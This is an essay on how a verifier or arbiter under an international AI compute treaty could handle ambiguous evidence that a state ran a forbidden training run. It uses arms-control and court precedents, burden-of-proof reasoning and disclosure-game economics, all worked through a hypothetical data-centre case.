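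South Africa built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and then had to persuade outsiders that it had kept none. Friend reports that it supported its claims with extensive documents and evidence at the sites, and he treats it as the leading example of a state that disarmed credibly. Its case weighs against the more pessimistic reading of Iraq, because it shows that an accused state can sometimes account convincingly for weapons that no longer exist. Iraq, by contrast, had kept poor records and deceived inspectors for years, and it may also have wanted its enemies to stay unsure.

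These cases show what can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Iraq alone shows that a state can be innocent of the main charge, admit inspectors and still fail to prevent a war. Even the successes are a somewhat weaker guide for AI, because they depended on physical evidence such as cargo, rock and tunnels, and a finished training run leaves very little physical evidence.

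## Who has to prove what when the evidence is ambiguous

The Security Council required Iraq to account for its old weapons, so gaps in Iraq's records counted against it. If Iraq's accusers had instead had to prove that the weapons still existed, the same gaps would have weakened their case. An AI treaty should settle who has the burden of proof before anyone makes an accusation, because the accused state's evidence will probably leave some doubt.

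Suppose the power sensors at Northgate flagged an average of 1,000 chips at any moment between April and June. B's declared work should have caused about 612 false alarms, and the run A alleges would have brought the total to about 1,350. The difference between 612 and 1,000 is far too large to be chance. B says a chatbot update at the end of March changed the chips' power use. If a hidden run was the cause instead, it would have needed about 405 chips. At half of peak speed, those chips could have done 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the quarter, about half of what A alleges but still over the limit.

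### Burden, standard and cooperation

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. A duty to cooperate requires a state to hand over records or let inspectors in, whichever side has the burden of proof. The accused state might therefore have to open its logs, and the accuser might still lose if the logs are inconclusive.

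The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is high. Suppose the arbiter has seen all the evidence and thinks there is a 30% chance that B is guilty. If the standard is the balance of probabilities, B wins whoever has the burden, because it is probably innocent. If the standard is 95% certainty, A cannot prove a breach and B cannot prove compliance, so whoever has the burden loses. The same is true for any probability of guilt between 5% and 95%.

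One way to choose a standard is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let F be the harm from punishing an innocent state, M the harm from letting a guilty one go, and p the probability of guilt. Punishing B has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected harm of pM. Punishing B is therefore better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If punishing an innocent state is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the arbiter should be at least 90% sure of guilt before punishing. Briefly pausing B's computing would do much less harm if B were innocent. If failing to pause a guilty state would be four times as bad as pausing an innocent one, the arbiter needs to be only 20% sure of guilt to order a pause. The same evidence can therefore justify a pause but not a penalty.

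### Where to put the burden

The best reason to make A prove a breach is that B can never fully prove its innocence. No search can rule out a small hidden data centre, so if B had to disprove every accusation, A could win just by making one. Accusations also take little effort to make, and A may learn something useful from B's answer even if A never believed the charge. But A has no access to Northgate's records. If A had to prove its case without them, it would almost always fail, and B would benefit from keeping bad records.

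The case for making B prove its compliance is that B controls the building and can easily prepare its evidence in advance. If missing records counted against A, B would have a reason to lose them. And if the treaty's supporters are right about the dangers of AI, wrongly clearing a state could be much worse than wrongly restricting one. Some ordinary regulation already works this way. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site, and nobody first has to show that the meat is bad. This is a good argument for making B earn permission to run its chips, but a weaker one for declaring B guilty of a past violation, especially at a hidden site that may not exist.

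One compromise is to require A to show credible grounds for suspicion before B has to answer. Each side would then provide what it is best placed to provide, with A giving its reasons and B drawing on its records. Deciding what counts as credible is difficult, particularly if A's grounds are secret intelligence. Powell's satellite images of trucks in Iraq would probably have met a fairly low threshold.

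Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the judge, and only the first has to shift to B. Once A has shown credible grounds, B would have to produce its logs, but A would still lose if the logs left too much doubt. This seems the fairest rule for Northgate's known chips. For hidden chips, B has no complete record to produce, so A should have to identify a particular site, shipment or supplier before B has to answer.

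Under such a rule, a finding that a state has a case to answer must not be treated as a finding of guilt. The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard of proof to confirm charges than to convict. In August 2005, after hearing the prosecution's evidence, its judges refused to dismiss a genocide charge against the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik. A year later they acquitted him of that charge. The International Court of Justice (2007) cited this case when it declined to give weight to the tribunal's preliminary rulings.

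### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its main evidence was a witness who said he had seen mines loaded onto the ships. The International Court of Justice (1949) found this insufficient because a charge of such "exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

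Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The Court said that a state's control over its territory does not prove that it knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to explain itself. It cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and it may have to say, up to a point, what it did to find out. Because the accuser often cannot get direct proof from another state's territory, the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse" to indirect evidence, provided the inferences from that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

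The indirect evidence against Albania was good. Albanian lookouts had been watching the channel closely, the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken more than two hours. After the explosions, Albania protested about British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

Under this approach, B's control of Northgate would not make it guilty, but B could not defend itself by saying it didn't know what a contractor did with the chips. A could build a case from power readings, chip purchases and staff movements if they all pointed to a violation. The 1,000 flagged chips would not be enough by themselves, because a software update could also explain why they were flagged.

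The Court was lenient about Britain's secrecy. Albania claimed that the British ships had been on a hostile mission, and the Court asked Britain for the naval orders. Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court said it could not draw conclusions from the refusal that differed from what the events showed. The ships had not opened fire even after two of them hit mines, which fitted Britain's account. This precedent would help B only if B had similar independent evidence.

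Britain had also swept the channel again three weeks after the explosions, without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence before someone removed them. The Court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty and warned that a right to seize evidence abroad would belong mainly to the most powerful states, but it still used what the sweep had found. A could conclude that raiding or hacking Northgate would be illegal but might still win the case. A treaty could reduce this temptation by letting neutral inspectors copy and seal B's logs as soon as A makes an accusation, before anyone decides who may read them.

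### Serbia's blacked-out records

Bosnia accused Serbia of responsibility for genocide during the war of the 1990s. Serbia produced records of its Supreme Defence Council with sections blacked out, saying those sections were military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to order full copies. It also argued that because Serbia was withholding the full copies, it should have to prove it was not responsible for the acts in question.

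The International Court of Justice did not order Serbia to provide copies, and it left the burden of proof on Bosnia. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the Yugoslavia tribunal. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, gave the same explanation in a report by IWPR, a news organisation that covers war crimes trials, titled *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* Bosnia had also suggested that the Court might draw its own conclusions, and the Court said only that it had "not failed to note" this suggestion. The Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it or been an accomplice.

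Al-Khasawneh (2007), the Court's vice-president, disagreed. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, he argued that the missing sections could reasonably be expected to show what Serbia's leaders intended and whether they were responsible. He thought the Court should have demanded them and, if Serbia refused, either shifted the burden of proof or drawn inferences more freely, as it had in the Corfu case.

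His approach seems better suited to Northgate. The Court could at least point to the large public archive available to Bosnia, but A would have nothing like it. If B's defence ministry withheld its logs and the burden stayed entirely on A, A would probably lose because it couldn't get the evidence.

The Yugoslavia tribunal was more sympathetic to people seeking a state's secret papers. *Orders to States for producing documents or information* is a digest by the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work. It says applicants only had to make a reasonable effort to show that the documents existed, since proving it would often be impossible. But the tribunal said that judges should order a state to produce documents only when really necessary. If the treaty requires B to keep Northgate's logs, A could easily show that they exist, so the argument would be about whether A needs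 them.

Bosnia and Serbia also disagreed about the standard of proof. Bosnia wanted the balance of probabilities, because the case was about a breach of a treaty. Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for the charge of genocide. For the charge of failing to prevent it, the Court required a high level of certainty that matched the seriousness of the allegation. It is unclear how serious the Court would consider an illegal training run, so the treaty should state its own standard, preferably as a percentage.

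The judgment is also a useful guide to the evidence B should offer. The Court treats material with caution if it was specially prepared for a case or comes from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it pays particular attention to evidence unfavourable to the side providing it. These standards favour the logs B committed to in July, and B would gain credibility by admitting that one of its servers had lost its logs.

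### What weapons treaties require

Arms control treaties put more of the work on the accused state than the Court does. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection has both the right and the obligation to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". This is a duty to try, so B could fulfil it even if some doubt remained. Because it is also a right, B could insist that inspectors look at its evidence. The accuser must not make unfounded requests, and inspectors may only look into the possible breach. The Convention's executive council can consider afterwards whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should bear some of the cost. The council appears never to have had to apply these rules.

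Nuclear safeguards provide for a finding between guilt and innocence. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA's Board can find that the Agency is "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board can make this finding, and report the matter to the UN Security Council, without deciding that any material is missing. It made this finding about North Korea in 1993, after the country had refused inspectors access to sites that might have shown how much plutonium it had made. The Board separately found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement, which was much easier to establish.

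An AI treaty should allow a similar finding. If B's logs were damaged in a fire, an arbiter could say that it was unable to verify what the chips had done, without accusing B of cheating. But other governments might treat that finding as a conviction.

Iran's case shows how the burden of proof can shift. GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report by experts for a Geneva security institute, says inspectors discovered that Iran had done nuclear research for 18 years without declaring all the work it should have. After intensive inspections, the IAEA still could not confirm that Iran was fully complying. In December 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, although Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were doing so under safeguards. Because Iran had concealed work in the past, which the IAEA's Board had already found to be a breach,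 it had to earn back a permission that other states had by default. B could reasonably expect better treatment if its record was clean.

The report also warns that states can misuse a treaty by basing accusations on things nobody can measure, such as intent or lack of trust. It found that no arms control treaty let a party take a dispute to an independent court for a binding ruling. A council of member states usually decides, and its members may vote according to their alliances.

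Some governments do not want an international body to rule on compliance. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, recount how the United States insisted, while negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, that the treaty's governing body should not vote on whether a state was complying. They argue that without an impartial body to decide, the only verdicts come from individual governments, usually unfriendly ones. A workable compromise for AI might be to let neutral experts publish what they found at Northgate and let member states decide how to respond.

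### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

Under Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chip owners must switch off their chips if the treaty's technical body decides that its methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" about how those chips are being used. Inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that the chips stay off.

The rule applies regardless of who caused the uncertainty. B would have to switch off its chips whether it had tampered with a sensor or a new kind of software had made the verifier's sensors useless. This is harsh, but it gives B a strong reason to run only software that inspectors can check, and it avoids a long argument about guilt while a dangerous run might still be going on. The draft also lets the technical body use more automation and less physical access at sites that matter for national security. That could make verification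 more acceptable to the defence ministry, though the ministry would still have to switch off its chips if verification failed.

A similar rule covers new training runs that need approval. The technical body may refuse one if the state does not give it enough access to the training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must also approve each run on site. If A is one of those countries, it could block B's lawful work by withholding approval, without proving anything. The draft should at least require written reasons and allow an appeal.

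The shutdown rule is about what chips are doing now, so switching Northgate off in September would not resolve A's accusation about what it did in May. If B installed better monitoring in September, it could switch the chips back on while the question about May remained open. A treaty therefore needs another way to respond to doubts about the past.

### Responding to doubt in steps

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, each more severe than the one before. They describe the responses only briefly and do not settle who should pay or what to do about a dishonest accuser, so the terms suggested here for Northgate are one possible version.

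During clarification, A, the accusing state, would put its accusation and its grounds in writing. It could show secret intelligence to the arbiter alone. B, the accused state, would then have to explain the flagged chips and produce records that support its explanation, such as the date of the chatbot update. Each side would pay its own costs. The discussion would take place privately in a standing commission, so A could not use it for publicity. A would have to file a new accusation to name another building.

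The two sides could test B's explanation together. The GCSP report describes a good precedent. American experts suspected that some Soviet nuclear tests had exceeded a 150-kiloton limit, while European experts looking at similar data disagreed. The Americans based their estimates on tests in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the shock than at the Soviet site, so they overestimated the Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country set off an explosion that the other could measure on site, and both considered the experiment a success.

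At Northgate, B could rerun the exact old and new versions of its chatbot that it had committed to at the time, each for a day on 1,000 chips. The old version should cause about 31 false alarms at any moment. If the update fully explains the increase, the new version should cause about 50. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, the test would cost $96,000, which A and B could split.

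An accused state's explanation is much weaker evidence if nobody has tested it. When anthrax killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the government blamed infected meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the anthrax had leaked from a biological weapons plant.

Suppose the new version causes only 35 false alarms. The update then explains less than a quarter of the excess, and a hidden run on the other 313 or so chips could still have reached 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier would next use its normal methods more intensively on the suspicious part of the building.

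Sampling only from the flagged chips can be much less intrusive than searching everywhere. If a hidden run lasted all quarter, about 30% of the chips flagged at any given moment belonged to it, so nine chosen at random from that group would have a 96% chance of including at least one chip from the run. Inspectors choosing from the whole building would have to examine about 180 of its 2,500 servers for similar confidence. B would have to produce the logs for the nine chips and enough data to rerun some of their work.

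The treaty's common budget should pay for the investigation, but B, the accused state, should pay for any extra work caused by its missing records. Baker and colleagues note that the cost of an investigation gives the accused a reason to keep its records in order. A, the accuser, should pay only if it acted in bad faith, for example by hiding evidence that it knew would clear B. If every mistaken accuser had to pay, poorer states might keep quiet about real violations. The inspectors, not A, would choose the chips, and they would tell A only the result.

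Suppose seven of the nine chips turn out to have done lawful work, but the other two belong to the defence ministry and their logs produce an unclear result. The verifier could then ask for more information than it normally receives. Baker and colleagues suggest widening access gradually. First, the automated checks could report more than a pass or a fail, such as how often the weights changed. Next, some of B's own employees could examine the records, then a wider group of people. Finally, the verifier might read B's code, though Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would give up confidentiality.

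At each stage, the verifier should have to explain why a less revealing check would not be enough. B should be free to offer a substitute, as under the chemical weapons rules. If B refuses a check and offers no substitute, the treaty could treat the refusal as a breach of procedure, separate from whether B carried out a forbidden training run.

Money is a poor remedy at this stage because B cannot get a secret back. The treaty could instead require A to accept the same level of disclosure at a comparable site of its own. An accuser with a real concern might agree to that, but one mainly looking for secrets would have more to lose.

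Baker and colleagues reserve a precautionary pause for emergencies. Switching off all of Northgate would cost about $960,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, or $29 million for 30 days, not counting the harm to users and the armed forces. Switching off only the ministry's 1,000 chips for 30 days would cost $1.4 million. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows a cheaper option, slowing the connections between the chips, which would let B continue most of its inference.

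A pause makes the most sense while a run is under way. A says this run ended in June, so stopping Northgate in September could at most prevent B from training the model further or using it there. B could have copied the model elsewhere months ago. The arbiter should probably refuse a full shutdown unless the investigation found signs of continued training.

If it did order a pause, inspectors should first copy any evidence that would be lost when the chips were turned off, and B would then have to show them that the chips were off. The pause should end after a fixed time, such as 30 days, unless the inspectors report new grounds for extending it. The common budget could compensate B if the suspicion proved wrong, and recover the money from A if A had acted in bad faith. Otherwise A could use pauses to damage a competitor.

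A state might commit many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. If ten separate findings each have a 30% chance of being a real violation, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest applying part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. For a finding with a 30% chance of being real, B might lose 30% of the computing allowance it would lose for a proven breach.

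This should deter a state that plans a series of ambiguous violations, but it also punishes innocent states that are unlucky or badly organised. The figure of 97% assumes that the findings are independent. If the same faulty sensor produced all ten, they would be little stronger as evidence than one. The arbiter should check for such a common cause first, and the penalty should be reversible, such as a temporary cut in B's allowance. Penalties would be easier to justify for violations the arbiter can establish with confidence, such as failing to keep the required logs.

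One charge that inspectors cannot confirm does not prove bad faith, but ten in a row would be suspicious if A never produced any evidence. Dorn and Scott note that the body enforcing the chemical weapons treaty can suspend a violator's rights, possibly including the right to demand challenge inspections. An AI treaty could impose a similar penalty on A by requiring that, for a year or two, another state support any accusation it makes.

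## What a refusal to disclose shows

When Serbia blacked out its military records, judges disagreed about whether to hold the gaps against it. An arbiter would face the same question if B refused to open Northgate. Economists have studied a simpler version, in which a seller knows how good a product is and decides how much to tell the buyer. They found that staying silent amounts to admitting the product is bad if the seller could prove its quality with certainty and without losing anything. A state with secrets can rarely prove its innocence without losing something.

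### When silence amounts to a confession

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but cannot lie, because the buyer can check the claim later at no cost. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying so. For the same reason, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

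The same reasoning could apply to Northgate. Suppose B's largest unreported run could have been 0, 1, 2 or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, all equally likely, and the penalty A imposes grows with its best estimate of the size. If B stayed silent whatever the true figure, A's estimate would be the average, 1.5. B would therefore do better to prove the figure if it was 0 or 1. Silence would then leave only 2 and 3, which average 2.5, so B would also disclose a figure of 2. B would stay silent only if the figure was 3, so A could infer it from the silence.

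Milgrom (1981) proves a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A seller can always disclose everything and get an accurate estimate, so no seller will accept an estimate worse than the truth. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high either. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

His proof assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. The second assumption fails if B says that a fire destroyed its logs and A cannot check. Suppose 10% of accused states are guilty and stay silent, 5% of innocent ones have lost their records, and every other innocent state discloses. About 69% of the silent states would then be guilty, so silence would suggest guilt but fall far short of proving it.

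Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This is another reason for inspectors, not B, to choose which servers to check.

### When proof costs something

*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines information as "proprietary" if releasing it makes the company that owns it less valuable. B's weights and training code clearly qualify. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, companies release only news above a threshold of quality. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) explains that a higher cost raises that threshold, so companies withhold more good news.

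A hypothetical example shows how quickly a refusal to disclose can lose its value as evidence of guilt. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accused states are guilty, and guilty states always refuse inspection because it would convict them. If the accuser, A, were certain that the accused state, B, was guilty, it would impose sanctions costing B $20 billion, and it reduces them in proportion to its doubt. An innocent state would lose secrets worth between zero and $30 billion in an inspection, with every value equally likely.

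1. A starts by treating refusal as proof of guilt, so refusing costs $20 billion. A third of the 900 innocent states have secrets worth more than that, and they refuse anyway.
2. A sees that 100 guilty and 300 innocent states are refusing. A refusal now implies only a 25% chance of guilt, so A cuts the sanctions to $5 billion.
3. Innocent states with secrets worth more than $5 billion now refuse too, which makes 750 of them. The chance of guilt after a refusal falls to about 12%, and the sanctions fall to $2.4 billion.
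4. The process settles with 93% of innocent states refusing. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt from 10% to only 10.7%.

If no state's secrets were worth more than $10 billion, A could keep treating refusal as proof of guilt, because every innocent state would rather disclose than face $20 billion in sanctions. But a second outcome would also be stable. If A took a refusal to mean a 13% chance of guilt, sanctions would be only $2.6 billion, 74% of innocent states would refuse, and 13% would be the correct estimate. Under the same sanctions policy and with the same secrets at stake, a refusal could therefore be anything from almost no evidence of guilt to near proof of it, depending on what both sides expect.

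Better outside evidence does not always help A either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is burdensome, better outside information can leave the recipient worse off. For instance, if power readings already make B look fairly innocent, B has less reason to offer a fuller proof.

### When a state wants to keep others guessing

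A state may refuse inspections even if they are almost free and reveal only whether it is armed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large power, A, deciding whether to attack a smaller one, B. B first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A does not know whether B's leader is "normal" or "crazy" (more likely to share weapons with terrorists, for example), and inspectors cannot find out.

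A may be a hawk, which attacks whether or not B is armed, a dove, which never attacks, or an opportunist, which attacks only if B seems weak. Suppose an opportunist's payoff from attacking an unarmed B is 3. If B is armed, the payoff from attacking is 10 lower, or −7, and the average payoff from leaving B armed is −4. An opportunist that knew B was armed would therefore not attack. If it does not know, and the probability that B is armed is q, its expected payoff is 3 − 10q from attacking and −4q from holding back. Attacking is better only if q is below 50%.

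If B is unarmed, it has good reason to refuse inspectors, because proving its innocence would invite an attack. An armed B may also refuse, because A might take an open display of weapons as a sign that the leader is crazy. If A would lose 20 by leaving weapons with such a leader and 7 by attacking, it would do better to attack. Armed and unarmed states then both refuse, so A can't tell from a refusal whether B is armed.

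Inspections can encourage B to arm. In the cases Baliga and Sjöström focus on, B always tries to get weapons if it knows A will find out whether it has them, because being visibly unarmed is dangerous. If B can keep A uncertain, it may be able to avoid the expense. Hawks and doves have already decided what to do, so they don't need the information and would prefer B to have less reason to arm. Only opportunists might want inspections. But if weapons are so expensive that B wouldn't try to get them even with full inspections, A gains nothing from ambiguity.

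The model shows that a refusal can be uninformative, but not that it usually is. The same assumptions allow an outcome in which B's weapons status always becomes known. The model fits Northgate loosely, because B has signed a treaty against the AI model it would be hinting at, and would risk sanctions by leaving A uncertain. B might still refuse if it feared an attack more than sanctions.

### When monitoring helps an attacker

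More likely, an innocent B would refuse because inspectors would learn other things. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side, but not so much that attacking the other becomes too attractive, and that sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

Suppose B would gain 10 from undetected cheating and lose 15 if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 40%, since 0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15. Now suppose every 10 percentage points of detection also give A military information worth 2, and A would lose 6 by breaking the agreement. A can be trusted to keep the agreement only up to a 30% chance of detection, which is too low to deter B. A method that revealed half as much information for the same chance of detection would raise this limit to 60%, and the two sides could agree on any chance of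 detection between 40% and 60%.

In their own, more detailed model, Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring exposed nothing useful to an attacker, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They expect the conflict to be worst when the banned activity looks like civilian work and happens alongside other secret work. Both are true of Northgate, where the same building houses defence ministry work and a chatbot.

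Iraq's refusals had an innocent explanation of this kind. Coe and Vaynman report that the office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. Baliga and Sjöström give Iraq as an example of deliberate ambiguity, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence that Iraq was trying to deter Iran in this way.

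In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might show that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers also worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. B's defence ministry might similarly refuse to disclose because its AI is worse than A thinks.

A narrower check can sometimes verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The two sides later agreed on less intrusive inspections, including X-ray checks outside a Soviet missile factory, which could identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

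### What refusing and passing are worth

How much a refusal should count against B depends on how often guilty and innocent states refuse. By Bayes' rule, the chance of guilt after a refusal is:

P(guilty | refuses) = g × r_G / (g × r_G + (1 − g) × r_I)

Here g is the chance of guilt beforehand, r_G is the share of guilty states that refuse, and r_I is the share of innocent states that refuse. Suppose g is 10% and guilty states refuse 95% of the time. If an ordinary inspection would expose so much that half of innocent states refuse too, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to:

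0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

If a confidential method, such as a secure enclave that outputs only "match" or "no match", cuts refusals by innocent states to 5%, the result is about 68%. The table gives the figures for 1,000 accused states. The last two rows assume that every state takes a test, and that 10% of guilty states and 98% of innocent ones pass it.

| What the state does | Guilty states (of 100) | Innocent states (of 900) | Chance of guilt afterwards |
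|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an ordinary inspection | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| Refuses a confidential check | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Passes the test | 10 | 882 | 1% |
| Fails the test | 90 | 18 | 83% |

The confidential method therefore helps A even when B refuses it. It also lets an innocent B reduce A's estimate of the chance that B is guilty from 10% to about 1% without revealing its secrets.

If the test is voluntary, the few guilty states that take it will probably be those that expect to pass. In the example, five guilty and 855 innocent states accept the confidential check. If all five guilty states pass, along with about 838 innocent ones, the chance that a state that passed is guilty is still only 0.6%. A pass is therefore strong evidence of innocence, but mostly because so few guilty states took the test.

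### What this means for the burden of proof

These numbers support keeping the burden of persuasion on A, but giving a refusal more weight when the method B refused would have protected its secrets. In the earlier examples, an arbiter needed to be 90% sure of guilt to punish B but only 20% sure to order a short pause. If B refused an ordinary inspection, the probability of guilt would be 17%, too low to justify either. If B refused a confidential check, the probability would be 68%, enough to justify a pause but not a punishment. A refusal alone could justify punishment only if no more than about 1.2% of innocent states would refuse, and it is hard to imagine a method that achieves this.

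Before drawing any conclusion from a refusal, the arbiter should therefore have to offer B the most confidential method that could answer the question. It would be fairly suspicious if B refused to let an enclave recheck its declared commercial run, but a refusal to open the defence ministry's logs to A's experts would mean little.

The treaty could also fine B for refusing. If secrets were worth at most $10 billion, every innocent state would choose to disclose rather than pay a fine slightly above that. But those states would lose secrets worth $5 billion on average, so a fine makes more sense once a confidential method has reduced that loss.

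B cannot prove that it has no hidden chips by opening anything to inspection. Grossman's paper suggests a partial substitute. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe later. B could similarly deposit $10 billion with a neutral bank and forfeit it if anyone proved within five years that it had a hidden data centre. If such a site had a 20% chance of being exposed in that time, the offer would cost a guilty B $2 billion on average. An innocent B would reveal nothing and would lose the money only if a finding were mistaken. However, a guilty state might consider a forbidden model worth $2 billion.

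### How far to trust these numbers

All the rates in the Bayes example are assumptions, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If 20% of innocent states refused the confidential check instead of 5%, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt to 35% instead of 68%. If the refusal rate stayed at 5% but the initial chance of guilt was only 1%, a refusal would raise it to 16%. Nobody appears to have good data on these rates. An arbiter should try a range of plausible figures and act only if the decision is the same across that range.

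Whether B refuses also depends on whether it trusts the method, which may have little to do with how secure the method is. If half of innocent states refused because they suspected that the enclave leaked, a refusal would mean only a 17% chance of guilt. An arbiter who assumed that just 5% would refuse would wrongly put that chance at 68%. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may also distrust a neutral monitor if it fears that a rival has infiltrated the monitor's staff. The treaty could reduce this problem by having every member test and approve the methods before anyone makes an accusation. B would then find it harder to claim in September that it had never trusted the enclave. It could still have a good reason to refuse, such as a newly discovered flaw, and the arbiter should let B explain.

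The accuser may also prefer not to be persuaded. Milgrom's game has another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores whatever the seller says and the seller reveals nothing useful. He sets this outcome aside as unreasonable because a buyer who ignores precise information about a product only hurts itself. But A competes with B and might gain from keeping B under sanctions regardless of the evidence.

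*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) explains that historians still disagree about whether the United States invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists or mainly to preserve its own dominance. If the second view is right, even perfect proof might not have prevented the war. Either way, Iraq's leaders had little to gain from honesty. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) finds that sanctions were unlikely to be lifted if Iraq revealed more, but continued denial also kept them in place.

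Suppose A would keep $15 billion of its $20 billion in sanctions even if B passed every test. Opening Northgate would then save B at most $5 billion, so an innocent B whose secrets were worth more than that would refuse, even if everyone treated refusal as proof of guilt. A could then cite a refusal that it had caused by being unwilling to lift more of the sanctions. The arbiter should therefore give B's refusal little weight unless A has promised in advance which sanctions it would lift, or which accusation it would drop, if B passed.
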